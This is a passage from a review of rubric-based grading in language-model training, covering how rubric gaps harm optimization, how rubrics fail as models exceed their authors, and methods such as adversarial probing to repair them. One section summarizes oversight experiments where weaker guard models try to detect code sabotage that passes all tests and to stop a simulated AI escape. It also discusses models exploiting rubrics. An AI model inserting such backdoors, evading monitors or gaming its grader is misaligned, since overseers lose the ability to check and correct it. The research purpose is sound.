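In this model, the person knows all $L$ attributes and how much each one matters, and is limited only in how many she can list. A rubric author who has never heard that freezing ruins vaccines couldn't follow the procedure. The theorems describe the harm from leaving an attribute out, but don't distinguish between an author who ran out of time and one who didn't know enough. That difference matters a lot for the claim that rubrics miss more as models improve.

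### Why mistakes about the best outputs matter most

A rubric does more harm by ranking the two best answers in the wrong order than by misordering two terrible ones. Training makes the model write more answers like the one ranked first, while terrible answers become rare, so their order matters little. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that formalizes this intuition.

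Let $r^*(o)$ be the true quality of an output and $r(o)$ the score it receives. In the standard set-up, developers maximize the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The penalty is a number $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two models' output probabilities differ. The policy that does this best is

$$\pi_r(o \mid x) \propto \pi_0(o \mid x)\, e^{r(o)/\beta}$$

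Training thus multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty, so training optimizes the score more strongly.

Zhang and colleagues then make two assumptions. They take true quality to be spread evenly between 0 and 1 among the starting model's outputs, like a percentile. They also assume that the score depends only on true quality, through a function $f$ that reorders the outputs but leaves the scores spread evenly too. Under these assumptions, the average true quality $V$ after training is

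$$V = \int_0^1 q(s)\, m(s)\, ds, \qquad m(s) = \frac{e^{s/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

Here $s$ is a score, $q(s)$ is the true quality that $f$ turns into that score, and $m(s)$ is how common the score is among the trained model's outputs. $V$ is also the chance that the trained model's output beats a random one from the starting model. The KL divergence does not depend on $f$, so for a given $\beta$, good and bad scoring rules move the model equally far from its starting point.

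The next table applies the formula to three scoring rules. One ranks all outputs correctly, one reverses the order within the worse half, and one reverses the order within the better half.

| Optimization | Correct | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
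| $\beta = 0.02$ | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

With gentle optimization, the three scoring rules produce similar results. With strong optimization, reversing the ranking of the worse half of outputs does almost no harm, but reversing the ranking of the better half undoes nearly all the progress. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a rule was close to optimal if it correctly identified and ordered the top 40% of outputs, even if it misjudged the rest.

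An unlisted error can do more damage than anything in the table, where outputs with top scores are never worse than average. The lorry plan is near the bottom in true quality, but its perfect score gives it the greatest exponential weight. A false rejection does damage less directly, by making the rail plan rarer, and the harm depends on the quality of the plans that replace it.

The assumptions leave out some of what makes rubrics difficult. If the score depends only on true quality, two equally good plans must get the same score, so the assumptions exclude a rubric that scores plans using lorries above equally good plans using trains. They also exclude ties between answers of different quality, although a rubric with ten criteria produces many of them. Because quality is a percentile, an answer that kills a patient ranks lowest, but its rank doesn't show how much worse it is than the next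 one up.

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from the prompts alone and then refine them by comparing pairs of answers. The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the most diverse set, they sampled 16 answers per prompt from several strong models. In one medical case, two great answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer met.

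They trained the small model Qwen3-8B-Base on each set of rubrics, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished version of the same model. They also checked how often each set of rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better. The pairs of high-quality answers came from Qwen3-8B, and the low-quality pairs came from the base model before this training.

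| Rubrics | Agreement, high-quality pairs | Agreement, low-quality pairs | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

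Zhang and colleagues counted ties as wrong, so agreement below 50% doesn't mean the rubrics were worse than guessing. The rubrics were much worse at telling high-quality answers apart than at telling low-quality ones apart, and great pairs helped most where, according to the theorem, accuracy matters most. In longer training runs in health and finance, models trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Refining the rubrics with four great and diverse pairs greatly delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

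Accuracy at the top doesn't perfectly match training results. The diverse pairs gave the best win rates with slightly lower agreement on high-quality answers than the other four great pairs, though a difference of 1.3 points on 1,000 prompts could easily be chance. A larger concern is that GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners. Zhang and colleagues did this deliberately, to keep differences in taste out of the comparison, but a fault that GPT-4.1 wouldn't recognize can't show up in the win rates. Scores on HealthBench, whose criteria came from clinicians, are better evidence, and they rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones.

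The theorem measures quality relative to the starting model's own outputs, so "the best outputs" means the best that this model can write. As models improve, a rubric has to be accurate about better and better work, and eventually about work that its author couldn't have produced. If authors judge such work less reliably, the theorem implies that strong optimization will do the most harm in those cases. The theorem can't establish whether they do. The experiment can't either, because GPT-4.1 was much stronger than the 8-billion-parameter model it wrote rubrics for, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was available to supply better answers. A developer training the strongest model in existence has no stronger model to supply such answers.

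## How the gap changes as models become stronger than the authors

Developers of the strongest models may increasingly have to rely on rubrics whose authors are worse at the task than the model. Gaps in those rubrics could matter more for three reasons. As ordinary failures become rare, the rubric causes a larger share of the remaining problems, even if it is no worse than before. A stronger model may also depart more often from the approach the author expected, or make errors that the author wouldn't recognise even if someone pointed them out. The first reason follows almost entirely from arithmetic. The other two need experiments, and the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

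### Fewer ordinary failures under the same rubric

Suppose a model solves a share $p$ of its tasks correctly, and the rubric wrongly fails a share $f$ of those correct solutions. Suppose too that the rubric fails every incorrect solution. The recorded failures then consist of the incorrect solutions, $1-p$, and the false rejections, $pf$. False rejections make up this share of them:

$$\frac{pf}{1-p+pf}$$

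The table shows what happens when $f$ stays at 5% and the model improves.

| Correct solutions | Recorded passes | Recorded failures | False rejections as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28.5% | 71.5% | 2% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 6.9% | 71% |

A correct solution is equally likely to be rejected in every row. But about one in 50 of the weakest model's failures would be a false rejection, compared with about 35 in 50 of the strongest model's. The flawed SWE-bench tests, for instance, hadn't gotten worse by the time the audits exposed them.

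An unchanged rubric can do more harm as the model improves. If a model solves a share $p$ of tasks and the rubric wrongly rejects a share $f$ of its correct solutions, the recorded score is $p(1-f)$, so differences in $f$ matter more when $p$ is high. Suppose one model solves 98% of tasks and has 5% of its correct solutions rejected, while a more conventional model solves 97% and has 3% rejected. The better model scores 93.1% and the conventional one 94.1%. If they had solved 30% and 29% of tasks, with the same rejection rates, they would have scored 28.5% and 28.1%, and the better model would have ranked first.

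The effect on training is larger. Suppose a policy makes sixteen attempts at each task and trains with GRPO, which compares each score with the group's average. If eleven attempts are marked as failed, each failed attempt scores about 0.7 standard deviations below average. If only one is, it scores nearly 3.9 below. For the model that solves 98% of tasks, that one attempt is more likely than not to be correct, and the update pushes the model away from it much harder than when failures were common.

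Unlisted errors can make up a larger share of a stronger model's errors without becoming more common. Suppose 50% of a weak model's outputs contain a listed error and another 5% contain an unlisted one, with no overlap. If a stronger model makes listed errors in only 1% of outputs and unlisted errors still in 5%, the unlisted share of all errors rises from 9% to 83%. The user is still better off, because the chance that an output with no listed error contains an unlisted one falls from 10% to 5%.

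The calculation also assumes that unlisted errors stay at 5%. If they fell in proportion to the listed ones, to 0.1%, they would still make up 9% of errors. A model that improves by learning more medicine should make fewer errors of both kinds, but training on the rubric rewards avoiding only the listed ones. The result for false rejections is therefore fairly secure, because it assumes only that $f$ stays roughly constant, while the result for unlisted errors depends on how the model improved.

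### Criteria that stop separating outputs

A rubric can also become outdated during a single training run. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked this in *RARE* by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, to write scripts for short videos, a task with no single right answer. Before training, the model wrote eight scripts for each request, and GPT-5.4 compared them and wrote three to eight criteria based on their differences. During training, the model again wrote eight scripts per request, and another model judged them.

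Tian and colleagues call a criterion saturated when all eight scripts get full marks on it and it therefore no longer affects the update. More and more of the initial criteria became saturated as training continued.

All eight scripts may deserve their marks on a saturated criterion, but saturation becomes a problem if they still differ in ways that the other criteria don't cover. GPT-5.4 looked for such differences by comparing the current scripts, and replaced up to three saturated criteria at a time. In one case, all eight scripts had full marks for including the requested elements. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier events. One script's ending did. In another, the ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained, so that script got zero.

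In 3,336 rounds of replacement, the new criteria separated scripts that had tied on the old ones 78.2% of the time. The best version of the method prompted GPT-5.4 to look for flaws instead of desirable qualities. On a fixed test scored out of 100, models trained this way averaged 75.8, compared with 72.0 for models trained on unchanging rubrics and 63.7 for the untrained model.

GPT-5.4 both revised the rubrics and graded that test, which could have favoured the revised version. Five doctoral students in computer science then compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which model wrote each script. A majority preferred the revised version's script in 38 pairs and the other in 13. The students weren't screenwriters, but their preferences make it unlikely that the gain came only from how GPT-5.4 judges scripts.

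Changing the rubric didn't always help. Tian and colleagues adapted two earlier revision methods to the same task, and both scored slightly below training on unchanging rubrics. The successful replacements also became less effective as training continued. When the experimenters tested a set of them on fresh scripts, 53.4% of the replacement rounds still left room for improvement after the first pass through the training data, and 43.4% did by the end of the second.

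GPT-5.4, the author of the criteria, was much more capable than the 4-billion-parameter model, and it could identify what was missing from them as soon as it was given new scripts. The experiment therefore supports the view that fixed criteria become less useful as a model improves, even while the author is still stronger. It doesn't test what happens once the model is stronger than the author.

### Leaving the expected route

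In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to professional commentators, and DeepMind put the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand. If the commentators had written a rubric for good play beforehand, the move would probably have lost marks. AlphaGo won the game, and players came to admire the move.

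Winning a game of Go doesn't prove that each move was good, but the game has a result that both sides accept, whereas a vaccine delivery plan has no result until someone carries it out. A famous example also can't establish a trend. To do that, researchers would have to give models of different ability the same tasks, count how often each departs from the reference solution, and work out how many of the departures are valid.

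OpenAI's recent mathematics is the most striking case of models working beyond any reference solution, though it doesn't provide that count. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of results, some with alternative proofs, and came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Many of the claimed results answer open questions.

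For an open question, nobody has a reference solution to divide into checkpoints. An examiner could still write a rubric with general criteria, such as "every step follows from the previous ones", but the judge would have to work out whether the solution meets them with little help from the rubric.

Proof software and specialists have done the checking instead. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). People have to read the arguments for the rest. One day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers. It also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports these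 corrections, citing Retraction Watch, and adds that the volume of work may make it hard for researchers to check it before it attracts wider attention.

An independent panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. So the number of valid results is still uncertain, and the early corrections are a poor guide to it because they include only the errors that people found within a day.

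OpenAI has described the same difficulty for problems with known solutions. In February 2026, it ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, at least a couple of which had been open for years before the people who set them solved them. A marking scheme could have been based on those solutions, but OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness on such problems is "hard to establish without expert review". By contrast, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* came with a Lean certificate for each argument, so a computer could check every proof.

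These results don't show that stronger models use unexpected methods more often. A model might settle an open problem with a standard technique that nobody had applied patiently enough. OpenAI also chose which results to publish, and released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the advisory panel had urged AI companies to disclose their prompts. OpenAI did not publish its prompts, according to International Business Times, which cites Scientific American. Without them, outsiders can't easily tell whether an unusual method came from the model or from a hint.

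On ordinary tasks, the trend may be the opposite. Models learn from a great deal of human work, and a more capable one may be better at predicting which solution an examiner has in mind. Training on rubrics derived from reference solutions would reward this skill. A stronger model might then use a narrower range of solutions than its predecessor, even if it could produce more.

Authors can also make rubrics less dependent on one route to an answer. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built rubrics for about 110,000 questions by having several frontier models write criteria and then merging the lists, partly because a single model's standards can "fail to recognize valid responses with distinct presentations". It then added harder criteria, taken from the differences between excellent and exceptional answers, so that strong models would not all reach the maximum score.

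Even Qwen3-235B, one of the strongest models Li and colleagues scored, averaged only about 0.6 out of 1 on the resulting rubrics. They take this to mean that the model has plenty of room to improve. But some of the missing 0.4 could instead come from good answers that lost marks because they differed from the answers used to write the criteria. Both explanations fit the average score, and the second becomes more plausible the more closely a hard criterion follows one exceptional answer.

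### Errors the author would not recognise

The sign error in OpenAI's manuscript was hard to find among hundreds of papers, but a specialist could confirm it once somebody pointed to the line. A rubric author who doesn't know that freezing ruins vaccines couldn't confirm the error in the lorry plan even if somebody pointed to it, so showing her more outputs wouldn't help.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well weaker models supervise stronger ones. They set up four games in which one model, the guard, tries to catch or stop another. They measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers. For each game, they also rated every model separately as guard and as opponent.

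All of these are Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the guard's rating in a game is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the guard's chance of winning is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

A guard rated 400 points below its opponent in the game wins one time in eleven. A 400-point gap in general ability can produce a larger or smaller gap in the game, depending on how much general ability helps each side. Engels and colleagues estimated this effect by fitting lines to the results.

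| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap | What greater general ability did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the hidden mafia player | 13.5% | Helped both sides, guards more |
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% | Helped guards, barely helped debaters |
| Backdoor Code | Spot deliberate sabotage in a program | 10.0% | Helped both sides, saboteurs more |
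| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% | Helped guards, barely helped the escaping AI |

The estimates already include a chain of intermediate guards, each supervising a slightly stronger model, wherever that improves the odds. A judge who picks a side at random in a debate is right half the time, so debate is less successful than it appears.

The low success rates are consistent with the concern about weak authors, but the last column complicates it. In Debate and Wargames, success depended mostly on the guard's own ability, and a stronger opponent was hardly more dangerous than a weaker one. You can't see this from a single figure for the gap. Based on these results, an author of a given ability might do about as well against a strong model as against a middling one.

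Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to an unlisted error. The saboteur has to insert a fault that lets the program pass all its original tests but give the wrong output on some input the saboteur chooses. The tests act as a rubric that misses the fault by design, and the guard has to find it by reading the code. Stronger saboteurs won more often, but mainly because more of their sabotage worked. When it worked, stronger saboteurs were no more likely to get it past the guard. This is evidence against the idea that faults become harder to recognise as the model improves, though only for small programs and faults that were often obvious to people.

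None of the games uses a rubric, so they are only loosely comparable to rubric grading. A guard has an easier job than a rubric author in one way, because it sees the finished work while the author writes criteria beforehand. Its job is harder in another way, because the opponents were told to deceive, whereas a model that sets a refrigerator to the wrong temperature usually isn't hiding anything.

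An author's ability to recognise a model's errors also depends on how many of them she shares. Suppose the model is wrong about 2% of the facts relevant to a task, and the author is wrong about 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the author knows better in about nine of every ten cases where the model is wrong. If she shares all of the model's mistakes, she can't recognise any of them, even though the capability gap is the same.

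Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much language models' mistakes overlap. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. For example, two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% by chance. If they agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

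They applied it to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing models of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

This matters for rubrics because models write many of them. If the best models increasingly share mistakes, a rubric written by one company's best model may omit errors that another company's best model makes, and the rubric's author may also miss them later. This problem would arise even if the two models were equally capable. A weaker author from a very different background might catch errors that an equally strong but similar author would miss.

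Judges in the same study scored models similar to themselves more generously. Nine judge models marked answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. Across all nine judges, similarity to the judge still predicted higher marks after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged.

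Another experiment by Goel and colleagues is more encouraging about weak authors, because it shows that a weaker model can be right where a stronger one is wrong. They trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on answers from models with 1 to 3 billion. Even after a larger model had trained on the correct answers, the smaller model still got some questions right that the larger one got wrong. The average results imply that these questions made up roughly a fifth of the larger model's remaining errors. Some of the smaller model's right answers were surely lucky guesses, but larger models trained on its answers did learn some of what it knew about these questions.

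All of this evidence comes from questions with fixed answers, and the researchers found correlations without directly changing how similar the models were. It also concerns models rather than human rubric authors, who may share fewer mistakes with models than models share with each other. If so, humans would be more useful as rubric authors than their overall ability suggests.

### Larger models under the same rubrics

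The most direct comparison of models of different strength under identical rubrics found the same trend in all of them. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical training run with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. At regular intervals, they measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. At each size, this share began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

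The share didn't climb faster for the 32-billion-parameter model, though it should have if stronger models exploited the scoring more. Changing the judge made far more difference than changing the model's size. With the strong judge, the share for the 7-billion-parameter model stayed between 15% and 21% and didn't rise.

But the comparison measures judge error, so it doesn't show whether larger models made more errors that the rubric omitted or lost more marks for valid answers. The larger models also trained for somewhat fewer steps, and each size had only one run. None of the three models was stronger than the frontier models that wrote the rubrics, which came from the RubricHub collection.

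The three models ended with similar scores from the training judge, although the panel scored the larger ones higher on the same criteria. A developer who saw only the training scores would have concluded that the three were about equally good, because the weak training judge missed a difference in ability that the better judges on the panel detected.

Li and colleagues also varied the judge. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on their medical rubrics, which raised its HealthBench score from 22.8 to 66.2 with a large judge and to 60.3 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a judge half the model's size. Good criteria can evidently make up for much of a judge's weakness, at least as HealthBench measures it. The result doesn't show whether a good judge could make up for a weak rubric author.

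### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of the experiments described so far varies the strengths of the rubric author and the evaluated model independently. Ma and colleagues had a different model write the olympiad marking schemes but kept the proofs the same. Mahmoud and colleagues changed the evaluated model but kept the rubrics the same. When only one changes, the effect of a wide gap looks the same as the effect of a weak author or a strong model.

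Suppose a strong author's rubrics falsely reject 4% of correct solutions from both a weak model and a strong model, while a weak author's rubrics falsely reject 8% of the strong model's. If the weak author's rubrics also reject 8% of the weak model's correct solutions, the weak author writes worse rubrics for both models, and the gap in ability between author and model doesn't explain the difference. If they reject only 4% of the weak model's, the extra rejections come from the combination of a weak author and a strong model. Researchers need all four rates to tell these cases apart.

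A suitable experiment could run as follows.

1. Researchers choose tasks where they can establish whether a solution is valid without consulting the rubric's author, such as proofs that somebody can formalise in Lean or programs with a large separate set of tests.
2. Authors at several levels of ability each write a rubric for every task, and models at several levels each attempt every task. The researchers score all the attempts with all the rubrics.
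3. The same strong judge applies every rubric, which keeps judge error roughly constant.
4. For each pairing of author and model, the researchers measure the share of valid solutions that lose marks and the share of real errors that cost none.
5. Each author then sees the rejected solutions and the unlisted errors, at first without comment and then with the relevant passage marked, and says whether anything is wrong. Some marked passages should be correct, to expose an author who agrees with every suggestion.

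If only the proportions change, the false-rejection rate for a given author will stay level as models improve, but false rejections will still come to make up most of the listed failures. If stronger models leave the expected route more often, that rate will rise, and most of the increase will come from solutions whose method differs from the author's. If authors can't recognise the errors of stronger models, marking the passage in the last step will help them less as the gap widens. More than one of these effects could occur at once, and their sizes could differ between proofs and programs.

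The experiment would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a false-rejection rate of 5% from one of 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 435 valid solutions for each rate, and more if many of the solutions answer the same questions. Errors would be harder to collect, because a model that errs in 2% of its outputs has to write 5,000 of them to produce about a hundred errors. Planting errors would be easier, but they might not resemble the mistakes a strong model makes on its own.

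The researchers should also include rubric authors from both the evaluated model's family and other families. Otherwise they could mistake the effect of shared blind spots for the effect of ability.

Experimenters would also need to measure ability without rubrics, because ranking models by rubric score could lead them to mistake a weaker model for a stronger one. After training on RubricHub's science rubrics, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 86.2 on ResearchQA, a benchmark with its own rubrics, while GPT-5 scored 77.6. Some of the training questions came from ResearchQA, which may have raised the smaller model's score. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, the smaller model scored 58.5 and GPT-5 scored 85.7.

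Such an experiment can use older models as the weak authors and current ones as the strong models, so researchers don't have to wait for systems that surpass everybody. But it requires tasks whose answers can be checked independently, and developers need rubrics least for those tasks. Treatment plans and legal advice would require panels of experts who know more than both the author and the model. For a model that surpasses every available expert, researchers could only extrapolate from results with weaker pairs of authors and models.

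## Finding missing criteria before and during training

Rubric authors can look for gaps before anyone uses a rubric, by inspecting it or trying to cheat it. They can also add criteria during training, as the model's outputs change. All these methods need a person or, more often, another language model to identify what is missing.

### What an inspection can find

Aich and colleagues identified nine kinds of rubric fault from experts' critiques of 85 rubrics. The table illustrates each kind with a criterion for the vaccine delivery task.

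| Kind of fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The plan is suitable" |
| Ungrounded verification | "The costs are correct", with no prices to check them against |
| Bundled requirements | One criterion for both the date and the budget |
| Missing criteria | No criterion for a deadline that the charity stated |
| Rigidity | "A refrigerated lorry carries the boxes" |
| Redundancy | Points for arriving by Friday and more points for not arriving after Friday |
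| Hackability | Points for listing ten risks, relevant or not |
| Misalignment | Points for a plan to advertise the clinic |
| Miscalibrated weights | More points for naming the recipient than for arriving on time |

Their experiment described earlier used 720 damaged rubrics. The researchers applied each kind of fault except miscalibrated weights to the 60 expert rubrics, damaging half the criteria each time. They repeated this on 15 of those rubrics, once with a quarter of the criteria damaged and once with three-quarters. They tested miscalibrated weights separately.

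Rigidity was easy to detect because the simulated panel's average content validity ratio fell by about two standard deviations when half the criteria became rigid. Deleting half the criteria had not lowered it. A panel reading the lorry criterion can judge whether a good plan needs a lorry, but it never votes on temperature if no criterion mentions it.

An inspection may therefore find some causes of false rejections but miss the omissions that let errors through. The result probably overstates how well inspection finds even rigid criteria, because the experimenters had a model write arbitrary restrictions on purpose. A panel could easily object to a criterion that demands one exact phrasing, but it would have to know that another kind of proof exists to object to the olympiad checkpoint that required Rolle or Descartes.

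One of the 17 statistics uses information from outside the rubric. The simulated experts list the task's objectives from the instructions alone, and the statistic measures how well the rubric covers that list. It fell by about 0.4 standard deviations after the deletions, but it fell by the same amount when the criteria became rigid or hackable, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean that criteria are missing. The list of objectives can also be incomplete. If none of the simulated experts thinks of freezing, temperature will be missing from their list as well as from the rubric.

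The category "missing criteria" is also narrower than it sounds, covering only requirements that the prompt implies, such as a subject line when the user asked for an email with one. Anyone can find such gaps by checking the prompt line by line. The charity's request mentions a date, a budget and a vaccine, but only someone who knows about vaccines can infer a temperature requirement from it.

Claude Opus 4.8 read 540 of the rubrics, 60 of them undamaged, alongside their tasks and tried to diagnose each one. It named the right fault, or correctly reported none, 56.7% of the time, and it recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A simple classifier identified the type of damage 75% of the time, but the comparison isn't fair because the classifier was given the change in each of the 17 statistics from the intact original, which Claude didn't see.

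An author can't tell whether a rubric is missing criteria by reading the rubric alone, because seven good criteria might cover all of a simple task but only half of a complicated one. To find an omission, the author has to compare the rubric with something else, such as the task, another rubric or an actual output.

### Cheating the rubric on purpose

Sadler's test of a list of criteria includes a search for work that does well on every criterion but isn't good. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, automate that search with a step called negative probing, which makes three calls to a language model:

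1. The model receives the task and the rubric, and writes the weakest plausible answer that still meets every criterion.
2. A reviewer, which sees the task and the answer but not the rubric, lists specific things that a careful expert would have included or got right.
3. A third call compares this list with the rubric and turns the valid faults that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria.

For the delivery rubric, the first call might produce a plan that specifies only a lorry, the coast road, a date, a price and a recipient. A reviewer with knowledge of vaccines would object that hepatitis B vaccine has to stay between 2 and 8 °C, and the third call would then add a criterion for temperature. Because the reviewer hasn't seen the rubric, it is less likely to treat a plan as good just because it meets the listed criteria.

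To avoid false rejections, the model also has to check in the third call whether an answer could be correct "via a valid alternative route" and still fail the new criterion. If so, it drops the criterion or gives it the lowest weight. The check applies only to criteria from this step, so the lorry criterion would not go through it.

Negative probing is one part of a longer procedure. Rubricon starts with five draft rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a stronger model's answers from a weaker one's. It then adds useful criteria from the other drafts, checks the prompt for uncovered requirements, and runs the negative probe. Next comes a "completeness probe", which involves writing a good answer that meets every criterion and asking a reviewer what the answer still lacks. Finally, a pruning step removes misleading criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues ran every step except the drafting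 twice.

They scored answers from eight models with both the generated rubric and one written by human experts, then compared the two rankings. The next table shows the average rank correlation over four benchmarks, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Stage | Agreement with expert rubrics | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five drafts | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Criteria added from other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
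| Requirements added from the prompt | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Criteria added after the negative probe | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Criteria added after the completeness probe | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Pruning | 0.408 | 26.7 |
| Second round | 0.428 | 32.3 |

The strongest rival method reached 0.393. Rereading the prompt didn't help on average, but writing a bad answer and looking for its faults did. The length of the rubrics alone doesn't explain the improvement, because pooling all five drafts produced rubrics with about 103 criteria, and these reached an agreement of only 0.402.

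This measure can't show that Rubricon finds things the experts overlooked, though. If probing found a serious fault that no expert had listed, and adding a criterion for it changed the ranking, agreement with the experts would fall. Human preferences between pairs of answers are a partly independent check. Rubricon's rubrics matched them 59.8% of the time, against 59.3% for the next-best method, a difference well within the margin of error.

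### What pruning removes

Rubricon's pruning step uses the difference between two pass rates. If stronger-model answers meet criterion $c$ at a rate $p_s(c)$ and weaker-model answers meet it at a rate $p_w(c)$, the *edge* is

$$e(c) = p_s(c) - p_w(c)$$

The procedure deletes a criterion if its edge is below −0.10, on the assumption that a criterion weaker models meet more often is flawed. It estimates the rates from five answers by the stronger model and three by the weaker one.

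This rule can remove criteria that cause false rejections. Suppose three of the stronger model's five plans use lorries and the other two use trains, while all three of the weaker model's plans use lorries. The lorry criterion has an edge of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the rule deletes it.

The same rule can also delete a criterion that catches an error only the stronger model makes. Suppose the weaker model never mentions a temperature, while the stronger model always gives one but sets it too low in one of its five plans. A criterion against freezing the vaccine then has an edge of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the rule deletes it. We can't tell from the pass rates whether a criterion is bad or is a good one that stronger models fail.

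Rubricon also deletes any criterion that a model rates as too easy for an evasive or weak answer to meet. This rule can easily remove prohibitions, because an answer that says very little breaks few of them. In one of the paper's worked examples, a user asks whether to give over-the-counter medicine to a friend whose throat is swelling after eating peanuts. Pruning removed seven criteria, all of them prohibitions, including one against telling the user that the friend could safely stay at home.

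On that question, pruning raised agreement with the physicians' ranking from 0.42 to 0.93. Every sample answer met three of the deleted criteria, so those three did not help rank the answers. Tkachenko and colleagues think future answers are unlikely to contain the faults such criteria check for, and that covering every conceivable fault is impractical. Deleting these criteria is reasonable for ranking existing models but riskier for training, because a model can start making an error that none of the sample answers contained, and listed faults are already a small part of many rubrics.

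They also tried comparing an answer with an expert's answer and turning the differences into criteria, but they abandoned this step because the new criteria treated the expert's particular choices as requirements. Reference solutions produce false rejections in the same way, so an attempt to catch more errors can easily make a rubric more rigid.

Rubrics from the full procedure worked better in training than those from the strongest competing method. Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts with each set of rubrics, then scored each model's answers to 500 other prompts against the physicians' criteria. The model trained on Rubricon's rubrics averaged 0.739, compared with 0.708 for the other. It also scored higher with two other judges. The experiment didn't include a model trained on Rubricon's unrefined drafts, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came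 from probing.

### Repairing a rubric after a confirmed attack

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use a related method with more checks. One round works as follows.

1. An attacker writes an answer meant to satisfy the current rubric and names a defect in it.
2. A judge grades the answer against every criterion. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A separate quality judge checks that the defect is really there and that it makes the answer substantially worse.
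4. A repair model rewrites the rubric to catch the defect.
5. The first judge regrades the answer, which must now fail at least one criterion. A reviewer also checks that the revision catches the right defect and leaves other valid criteria intact.

The procedure runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if three consecutive rounds produce no accepted revision. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks until the repair adds a check on the location.

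In tests on pairs of answers where one is known to be better, rubrics written directly from the question gave the better answer a higher score 70.1% of the time, counting ties as half. The best rival method, from Zhang and colleagues' work on high-quality answers, reached 74.0%, and RubricArmor reached 77.1%.

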